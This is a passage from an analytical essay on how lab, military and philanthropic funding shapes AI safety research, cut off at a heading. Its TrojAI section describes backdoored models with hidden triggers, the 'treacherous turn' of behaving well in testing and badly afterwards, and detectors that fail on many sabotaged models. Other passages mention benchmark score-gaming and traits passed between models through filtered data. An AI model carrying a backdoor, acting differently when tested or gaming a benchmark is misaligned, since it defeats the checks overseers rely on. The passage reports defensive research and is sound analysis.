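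Some grants are already large enough to change what gets studied. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution was nearly half as much as it had committed to the whole field in 2025. Grants for training and first jobs may have the most lasting effect, because newcomers have no earlier topic to go back to and will soon have skills that make the funded topic harder to leave. A student choosing a first project should therefore be more careful about a targeted grant than an established researcher who can return to other work.

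### When is it wrong for a funder to steer?

Funders that can't pay for everything have to choose what to support, and choosing well is part of their job. Thomas Insel said that the National Institute of Mental Health, which he then directed, used targeted grants partly to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected" and to support risky research that ordinary reviewers might reject. A charity that funds work on a danger everyone else has overlooked is doing the same. Scholars also disagree about which effects of funding count as harm. Holman observed that philosophers of science and specialists in research policy have drastically different attitudes to industry's influence. Someone who values basic science may see a move towards practical work as a loss, while someone who wants new treatments may see it as a success.

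The tobacco council's grants would have looked much like Insel's at the National Institute of Mental Health on paper, since both paid capable people to study subjects the funder had chosen. But the tobacco companies stood to lose a fortune if scientists agreed that smoking caused cancer, and they chose topics that drew attention away from that link. The institute had no comparable reason to avoid a question. A researcher can look for the same warning sign in a lab or agency by asking which findings would hurt it most, and whether it has ever funded anyone to look for them.

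A funder with a stake in the results does much less harm if others pay for the research it avoids, unless its grants draw most of the available researchers away from that work. Even a funder with no stake can do damage when it dominates a field, because its mistakes about which topics matter affect what the whole field studies.

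## What has frontier lab money done to AI safety research?

The debate about technology companies' money in AI research largely began with a comparison to the tobacco industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that large technology companies were influencing universities in much the same way as tobacco companies had. They wrote that funding academics helps a company look responsible, influence what universities and individual scientists do, and learn which academics are sympathetic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reproduces their comparison and finds the similarities striking.

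The comparison shows that technology companies have the means and a motive to influence research, but not that they have succeeded. Frontier labs also differ from tobacco companies because many of their leaders and staff publicly warn that their products could be extremely dangerous. Since 2021, other researchers have tried to measure the money's effects.

### What labs offer outside researchers

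Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to do safety research for a few months. Anthropic gives its fellows $3,850 a week for four months to work on a project "aligned with our research priorities", and hopes each project will lead to a paper or other public output. It also provides each fellow with about $15,000 a month for computing, according to the University of Chicago, so a fellow costs roughly $125,000, not counting the time of the Anthropic researchers who mentor them.

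OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship in April, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priorities include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows receive a stipend, computing power and a mentor, and must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

Both companies therefore openly steer fellows' choice of topic and encourage them to publish. None of OpenAI's listed priorities is specifically about how fast companies should build or release models, though one of them, ethics, could include it. The fellowships are also a route to a job. More than 40% of Anthropic's first fellows later worked there full time, according to an Anthropic advertisement reposted by Gravityer. As with mathematicians and the NSA, the hope of a job may matter more to young researchers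 than the grant does.

The labs' joint AI Safety Fund also sets topics in advance. It called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. In its December 2025 round, it chose 11 recipients from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total. The recipients included Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. The fund's corporate contributors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

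The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The forum is an industry association founded by the same four companies, so the fund lost its main protection against their influence because Meridian closed, not because of a dispute. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles.

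Many more researchers receive free or discounted use of models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer academics AI models or computing power, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Nine programmes stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last. A researcher who does not know when access will end cannot easily plan a two-year study, and has a reason to avoid annoying the provider. Lavinda did not examine whether the terms restricted topics or publication.

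Special access to a company's data or unreleased systems tends to come with tighter conditions. Strauss, Moure and colleagues report that academics who partner with a company for such access typically need its approval before publishing. Evaluators who test unreleased models negotiate their own agreements.

### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model helped identify those on safety and reliability, and the team divided credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors.

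Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. But the companies' most influential safety work was on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did nearly all the influential work on ethics and bias.

The team then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with risks from AI products already in use. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Strauss and colleagues concluded that the companies severely neglect these risks. Their counts for individual subjects are more mixed.

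| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Invented facts and other errors | 16 | 8 |

The share of papers about errors, which annoy paying customers, was twice as large at companies as at universities. Companies published much less on medicine and finance, but universities have medical and business schools, so some difference is unsurprising. The gap on misinformation is harder to explain innocently, though companies published only eight papers on it. A keyword search also misses papers that describe the same risk in other words.

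Many university researchers also take company money, so comparing universities with companies doesn't fully isolate the effect of that funding. Neither the universities nor the companies had a paper on addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them, despite lawsuits over both. Companies rarely let outsiders see their records of how people use their products. That restriction may have shaped university research more than company grants did.

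Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They think it has led researchers to look for danger in the model itself and focus less on how companies sell and use it. If they are right, the imbalance would not disappear without lab funding, because several of the field's biggest charitable donors share this concern.

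*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on understanding models, including how they function internally, fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of the field, fell from 18% to less than 1%.

The subjects that grew closely resemble OpenAI's list of priorities. But companies also released the first popular chatbots during these years, and researchers wanted to study them. *Whose Safety?* links the shift to the spread of chatbots and does not test whether funding played a part. A subject's share could also shrink without less work being done on it, because the field grew so much. The figures are consistent with labs having steered the field, but they would probably look similar if researchers had simply followed the technology.

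### How much industry money goes undisclosed

Nobody has a complete count of the AI research that companies fund. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with declared company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of the company-funded ones were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with no declared funding.

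Companies may have backed researchers who were already successful, or given them computing power that improved their work. The data stop in 2022, cover AI in general rather than safety, and exclude any funding that authors did not acknowledge. Gnewuch and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The two figures differ so much partly because an author can have ties to a company that did not fund the paper.

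The most careful study of undisclosed ties concerns social media, where researchers also depend on companies for data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Journal rules required authors to disclose such ties from the previous three to five years.

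Of these papers, 49% had a tie that the authors should have disclosed, but only 20% contained enough information for a reader to identify one. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. The true figures are probably higher, because when Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic editors, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

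Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found signs that industry influences which questions get studied. Industry ties were unusually common in papers on why people share misinformation and rare in papers on how the platforms themselves work. That pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame users. But the researchers could not tell whether industry had changed scientists' interests or had chosen people whose interests already suited it. Most ties were past collaborations, which may influence a researcher less than a salary.

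There is less evidence about AI, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that a 2024 article on how governments should regulate AI did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. Regulation could have affected all five authors' companies.

Researchers who fail to disclose a tie are not necessarily trying to hide it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes authors who acknowledged company funding and declared no competing interests in the same paper. They probably thought the money was irrelevant. Some researchers now have to answer more specific questions. A checklist completed for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers free computing, shares and relatives who work for AI companies, whether or not the authors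 think these affected the research. The answers even list about $70 of model use and the public grant that paid for it.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over lab money concerns FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced in November 2024. It consisted of very hard, unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems and that a good score would therefore prove real ability.

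OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the company paid for 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch did not give the price, but one commenter used its job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make.

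Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, but not which one, and others did not know that a lab was involved. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to stop the problems leaking. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. That same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper, but did not say that OpenAI had the solutions.

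A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought the arrangement to wide attention in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians "a non-negotiable part" of the deal. In a later statement, Epoch admitted that the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

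Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters thought that even a written promise would not be enough. A company that has the problems and answers can test each experimental version of a model on them and keep the changes that raise the score, without training on the problems. Some contributors had probably hoped to give the public early warning of dangerous abilities, but they had given one lab a tool for building those abilities faster.

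In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer doubted that the 50 reserved problems would help, because OpenAI would receive the questions and could pay other mathematicians to solve them. He also predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch assess o3 independently.

He was wrong about the assessment. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, as BusinessGhana reported. The gap did not prove that OpenAI had lied, because its December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's, and the 25% had come from a version with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems. But the new score was unflattering, and Epoch published it while OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, was still commissioning harder problems from it.

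Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part. It now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In July 2026 Epoch launched a separate collection of unsolved problems, which it owns outright. Anyone can buy the programs that check the answers, and the proceeds help pay for the work. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, so Epoch still relied on OpenAI for this income.

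FrontierMath is a clear case of a funder obtaining silence, but a poor example of one obtaining a favourable result. The silence mostly harmed the mathematicians, who were not party to the contract and had no chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI.

### Safety staff who left and safety staff who published

Researchers employed by a lab depend on it for their team's existence as well as their pay. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to use the 20% of computing power it had pledged to alignment research. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and moved the remaining members to other groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed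 to doing it. Leike moved to Anthropic, another frontier lab, which suggests that he had lost faith in OpenAI rather than in lab funding generally.

OpenAI disbanded another team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on preparing for very capable AI. Brundage thought it reasonable for a company to limit some of what its staff publish, but said OpenAI's limits had become too much for him.

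Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from ever criticising the company, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and dropped the terms. For many employees those shares were worth far more than a research grant, so this is probably the strongest evidence that a lab used money to discourage criticism.

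Two resignations in 2026 drew more attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

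Hubinger's estimate shows that an employee can say alarming things about AI in general and keep a senior job. Coxon and Robinson instead criticized how particular companies behaved, and they did so as they were leaving. People who resign in protest are not typical of their colleagues, and outsiders cannot check most of what they say about a company's culture. But Robinson's job had been to describe OpenAI's safety work to the public, so he was unusually well placed to notice any difference between what the company reported and what it did.

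Lab-paid researchers do publish findings that their employers might prefer not to be true. The safety report that OpenAI released with o3 showed that the model invented answers to 33% of questions in a test about people, about twice the rate of the older o1. The smaller o4-mini did so 48% of the time.

Anthropic's fellows found that training one model on another's output can pass on the first model's traits. A model made to favour owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even through strictly filtered data, provided both models started from the same base model. AI companies often train models on text written by other models, so the finding was unwelcome for the industry, but Anthropic uses it to advertise its fellowship programme.

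These examples show independence, but all of them concern flaws in models, which a lab needs to know about and can try to fix. It is much harder to find comparable papers by lab staff on their managers' decisions, such as whether to release a model early. Outsiders also cannot count the results that labs don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that the lab may have been withholding research for competitive reasons.

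### The philosophers' letter

Labs also hire people to think about ethics. In July 2026 the philosopher Harvey Lederman announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and the character of its models, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations*. The same month, Cailin O'Connor, who had also worked on the study of social media papers, and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry.

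The letter covers any conflict that "would reasonably appear to relate" to an author's research (quoted in Leiter Reports, 2026). In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender explained that philosophy had few rules on conflicts of interest because it had previously received so little private money. About 170 people had signed the letter by the time the piece appeared, and an editor of *The Journal of Philosophy* said the journal would consider the proposal.

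Some of the philosophers whom disclosure would affect supported it. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to it but asked whether journals would later refuse papers with industry funding. Callender answered that he and O'Connor wanted transparency, not a ban. Patrick Lin signed the letter but worried about the paperwork. He doubted he could work out who had sponsored every conference trip he had taken in 20 years, and asked why authors should not also have to declare their religion and politics. O'Connor replied that companies are often trying to protect a dangerous product, and so push research systematically in one direction.

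The most substantial criticism came from *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and had taken no money from the industry. The essay accepts the main proposal, because readers of a philosophy paper cannot see which questions the author chose to ignore. But it objects to making authors disclose close friendships with company employees or ties that predate the rules. It also argues that a bias toward criticizing AI distorts the field more than industry ties do, since most philosophical work on AI is critical and critical papers are easier to publish. It adds that large charitable foundations shape research at least as much as technology companies do.

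If that is right, a few industry-funded enthusiasts might make the literature more balanced. But the essay gives no count of critical and favourable papers, and its argument supports wider disclosure, since readers would benefit from knowing about charitable grants as well.

Lin also asked whether the rules should cover reviewers and editors. The study of social media research suggests they should. Editors with undisclosed industry ties had handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and some had handled papers by their own recent co-authors. AI safety could easily have the same problem, because the field is small and its most experienced reviewers have often worked for a lab.

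### Bias, steering and silence

Evidence that lab money biases findings is still weak, mainly because nobody has compared the verdicts of lab-funded and independent evaluators on the same model. Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the neutrality of company research, but they were giving their impressions. In the closest thing to a test, Epoch AI compared the scores that developers reported on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with its own results and found that most agreed closely. But scores are easy to check, so a company that inflated one would risk being caught. Deciding whether a model is safe takes far more judgement, and studies in other fields found the largest bias in findings that depend on judgement.

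There is stronger evidence that labs steer research, since they openly choose the topics they pay for. It is less clear whether they have drawn researchers away from other subjects, because a fellow who studies how to defend a chatbot might have done so anyway. A study could help settle this by comparing what applicants who narrowly won a fellowship and those who narrowly missed one are working on five years later.

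Limits on what people can say are the best-documented effect of lab money on safety research, because they are written into contracts. OpenAI's exit agreements and its deal with Epoch both included such limits, which in each case became known only after someone complained in public. Neither contract hid a finding that a model was dangerous, and no such case is yet known. For researchers considering lab money, the clauses on disclosure and criticism therefore deserve at least as much attention as the promise of scientific independence.

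## What comes with military and intelligence money for AI safety?

The best-documented military and intelligence programmes on AI safety come from DARPA and IARPA. Neither agency does much research itself. A programme manager sets a technical goal, pays several outside teams to work on it and usually closes the programme after a few years. The programmes with the clearest public records, GARD, TrojAI and SABER, all deal with enemies who try to fool or sabotage an AI system. That focus leaves out most alignment research.

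### What the agencies paid for

DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program in 2019. Researchers had shown that altering a stop sign's appearance could make a self-driving car's software read it as a speed limit sign, and DARPA (2019) called such tricks an "acute safety challenge". Existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the agency wanted defences that would work against broad categories of attack.

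According to DARPA's *GARD*, the teams included researchers from Google, IBM, the University of Chicago, the nonprofit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies. They released a free platform for testing defences, along with a free dataset and training materials. They also improved a toolbox that had begun outside the programme, as DARPA (2021) acknowledged. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, told MeriTalk that fields such as cryptography had "embraced transparency" and improved as a result. Cryptographers won much of that openness against the NSA's wishes, so a defence official's praise for it marks a change.

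Little is public about GARD's total cost. Intel, which led another team with Georgia Tech, called its four-year share "multimillion-dollar". DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, as the programme wound up. DARPA also passed new defensive tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

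IARPA's programme, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), funded work on models that have been sabotaged with a back door, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant in ordinary tests and appears when the input contains a secret trigger. In 2020 IARPA began paying teams to detect back doors, and in 2022 it extended the programme to include removing them. The teams came from universities such as Purdue, Indiana and Boston, and from research contractors such as SRI International and Peraton. NIST, the civilian standards body, trained sabotaged models to test the teams' methods and published datasets and a leaderboard. The programme's total cost does not appear to be public.

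TrojAI's work is closely related to a central worry in alignment research, that a model might behave well during testing and badly afterwards. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) lists this "treacherous turn" as a subject for future work. It also reports that models can develop trojan-like weaknesses without being sabotaged, and that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix them.

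The report openly describes failures. Reliably removing a back door remains an unsolved problem, and Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis. Four teams' detectors scored perfectly on one official test of language models, but on 12 other sabotaged models the worst detector did little better than guessing. This openness fits the idea that an agency with no product to defend will often prefer the truth to good news, but readers cannot tell from a public report whether the agency kept other findings secret. TrojAI also did little work on AI agents or on models with more than seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it left the systems that most worry safety researchers largely untested.

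DARPA's SABER programme is much more plainly military. The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes a two-year programme to build tools for a red team, which plays the enemy. The red team will try to slow down self-driving ground vehicles, and then to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. DARPA wants to know whether attacks that succeed in laboratories would also succeed in the field.

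The two known recipients are arms companies, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin (*Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). BAE Systems received $3.9 million (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). DARPA expects to do some of the work in secret. It plans to share the lessons to help put the technology into use, but has not promised free public tools like GARD's.

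### Who decides what researchers can publish?

American universities that take defence money rely on National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985 after disputes over scientific secrecy, including one over cryptography. It covers fundamental research, which is basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the government should leave such research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency should formally classify the work instead of pressing researchers to keep quiet. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

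The directive leaves important gaps. The government can still classify a project, and laws such as those on arms exports still apply. A president could also withdraw the directive, because it is a policy and not a law. The biggest gap is that it protects only fundamental research, and the funder can decide what counts as fundamental. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), a call for proposals published in August, lets applicants argue that their work is fundamental but gives the government "sole discretion" to decide. If the government decides against them, the award will include limits on publication.

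Those limits usually mean prepublication review. A standard clause in defence contracts forbids the contractor to release unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's approval, unless the information is already public or the agency has agreed that the research is fundamental. A researcher who ignores this clause breaks a contract, whereas the NSA's review of cryptography papers was voluntary.

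A clause that lets the sponsor block publication can also affect who may do the research. American export rules generally exempt fundamental research, but a university that accepts such a clause can lose the exemption. If the work involves technology on an export control list, the university may then need a government licence before foreign students can see that technology, even on campus. Their professor may find it easier to move them to another project.

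The legal form of the award matters too. American agencies are meant to use a grant to support research for a public purpose, and a contract to buy something for their own use. DARPA also uses two forms that fall between a grant and a contract.

| Type of award | Government's purpose | Its part in the work | Basic cybersecurity certification under DARPA's August 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Support research for a public purpose | Small | Call does not offer grants |
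| Cooperative agreement | Support research for a public purpose | Substantial | Not needed |
| Contract | Buy something for its own use | Specifies and checks what it buys | Needed |
| Other transaction | Pay for research or a prototype outside most purchasing rules | Open to negotiation | Needed |

The certification applies to contracts and other transactions even when the research is fundamental. A small university group may struggle with this paperwork, which favours large contractors.

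Terms can vary widely within one agency. DARPA's 2019 call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, allowed all four types of award, while its SABER programme offers only contracts and other transactions. SABER's lead organisations must be American, be able to handle secret material, and have at least three managers who are US citizens with security clearances. These rules exclude most academic AI safety groups, whether or not they object to military funding.

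Even DARPA's open research favours US citizens. Under the August 2026 call, foreign organisations and individuals can take part if security and export rules allow it, but DARPA checks senior researchers for foreign influence before it makes an award for fundamental research. A university can also request up to $150,000 a year extra to support a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who is a US citizen. The money is meant to train "clearable scientific talent", meaning people who could later get a security clearance. If a student paid this way leaves, only another citizen can replace them. Thurston complained in the 1980s that military grants left some students better off than others, and DARPA's extra funding explicitly does this on the basis of citizenship.

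### A civilian institute with security partners

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology department, so researchers can take its money without signing a defence contract. Its Alignment Project has funded work in several countries, which rules like SABER's would have prevented.

The UK's AI Security Institute still has close ties to the security services. It grew out of a government body whose 2023 advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in February 2025. Ministers said it would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on the risks of advanced AI, and with the interior ministry on crime.

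Security agencies have knowledge that civilian researchers lack. Someone testing whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon has to know which facts are dangerous, and many of those facts are secret. For this reason, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Refusing all contact with security agencies would make such tests worse.

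Outsiders cannot check secret tests or know whether a security partner asked the institute to leave something out. A researcher who studies alignment theory on a British grant has little reason to worry about this, but one who tests unreleased models for the institute should ask whether its security partners or the lab can withhold the results.

### Does reliability make weapons safer?

Armed forces and safety researchers both want AI systems that work as intended. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank could kill the passengers and also set back the army that sent it. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages DARPA's SABER program, argues in a DARPA article that soldiers "deserve to know the AI they're using is secure".

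But the agencies also expect better defences to lead to more military use of AI. In its call for SABER, DARPA warns that the known weaknesses of AI models "may reduce [Department of Defense] willingness to adopt AI-based solutions". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* similarly explains that someone has to defend commercial AI before the military can trust it.

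Suppose a targeting system picks the wrong target in 10% of strikes, and safety research halves that rate. If commanders then use it for 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrong targets rises from 10 to 15. But if the extra 200 strikes would have happened anyway, using older methods with the same 10% error rate, the total falls from 30 to 15. The effect depends on whether the better system adds strikes or replaces less accurate methods, and there seems to be no good public evidence on this for AI. Tests can also reduce use, because a drone that does badly in SABER's exercises may never reach a battlefield.

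Military reliability is also narrower than what AI safety researchers usually mean by safety. A secure weapon follows its operator's orders despite enemy interference, even if they are unlawful or unwise. Some of the defensive research also has offensive uses. A toolkit for defeating American drones in an exercise could help defeat another country's drones. Kuipers refuses all military work. For anyone who doesn't, GARD's open tools are fairly easy to defend because civilians can use them too, while defending SABER requires some confidence in how the American military will use what it learns.

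### Would anyone else have paid?

TrojAI is the best example of work that might otherwise have gone unfunded. To compare back door detectors fairly, someone has to build many models with known back doors, hide some of the models from the competing teams and run every team's software. The testers trained 209 models for just one round of language model tests. This kind of testing is expensive and earns academics less credit than inventing a new method. IARPA was ready to pay for it in 2019, before most people had heard of large language models.

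The argument is weaker for GARD, because its recipients included Google, IBM and Intel, which could have paid for research on the security of their own technology. Charities could also afford such a programme now. The $10 million DARPA requested for 2024 was about 6% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year, and about 1% of what it expected to commit in 2026. Still, a charity that could pay may have other priorities. Reese and colleagues felt TrojAI was ending too soon, and looked to other DARPA and IARPA programmes, not charities, to continue the work.

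No charity could replace DARPA in the SABER program, because only the armed forces can lend military drones and share the relevant secrets. So the claim that nobody else would pay is most convincing for research that depends on military equipment and secrets, which is also the research that opponents of military funding like least.

### Researchers who refused

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to much of today's AI, left Carnegie Mellon University for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because the defence department paid for most American AI research and he did not want its money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports basic science, helped to fund him instead. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built an image recognition system so much better than its rivals that the field changed direction.

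Hinton's refusal deprived American universities of one of the most important researchers in AI and helped make Toronto a centre of the field. His ideas still reached weapons, because he published them and armed forces now use neural networks widely. He also needed a Canadian funder that would support unfashionable work for many years. His example is more encouraging for countries and charities hoping to attract researchers than for anyone hoping to slow military AI by refusing a grant.

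A boycott in 2018 got a much faster result. KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, had opened an AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and a newspaper reported that it would help develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, organised a boycott by more than 50 colleagues from about 30 countries, including Hinton and Bengio. They promised not to visit KAIST, host its researchers or work with it until its president, Sung-Chul Shin, ruled out autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. Shin did so, and Walsh called off the boycott within a week.

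The boycott worked because the demand was narrow, KAIST could easily meet it, and a research university needs foreign colleagues. But the centre stayed open, and Shin said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons. The researchers got a public promise that others could hold KAIST to, though it is unclear whether the boycott changed any of KAIST's research.

Google's staff had more bargaining power because the company needed them. In 2018 they learned that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Several thousand signed a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international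 norms.

After Google left Project Maven, the military found others to do the work, as it had after the SDI pledge. The software company Palantir became a main supplier, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on its largest Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. In February 2025 Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google's staff had kept the company out of one project and won a policy that lasted less than seven years. A lab can change such a policy without asking the researchers who joined because of it.

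### When the lab is also a military supplier

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A safety researcher who turned down DARPA funding and joined one of these labs was therefore working for a military supplier anyway. The contract was a small part of Anthropic's income, but the dispute that followed shows that a customer can put great pressure on a lab even when it provides little of the lab's income.

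Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The ban also covers contractors' use of Claude in work for the department.

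Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing military work the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

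On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

Under the appeals court's reasoning, a military customer may now treat a model's refusals as a security risk. Alignment researchers at a lab help decide what a model will refuse to do. The Pentagon may therefore take an interest in the work of researchers who accept a lab's money, even if they have never applied for a Pentagon grant.

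## Is philanthropic money more independent?

Researchers can more easily turn down lab and military money if other funders will support them, and doing so makes them more independent if those funders have no stake in the labs. Growth in charitable giving since 2024 has made other funding easier to find. But several of the field's largest donors own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, or have moved such shares into a charity.

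*The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal by a philanthropic fund, argues that donors might still be better funders than labs. It makes the familiar point that researchers paid by someone else can criticise labs more freely. It also argues that labs tend to fund work that matches their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities, and to neglect alignment theory and experiments on small models. The fund was asking for donations, so it had its own reason to stress these differences, and its argument works only if the donors' interests differ from the labs'.

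### Which donors have a stake in a lab?

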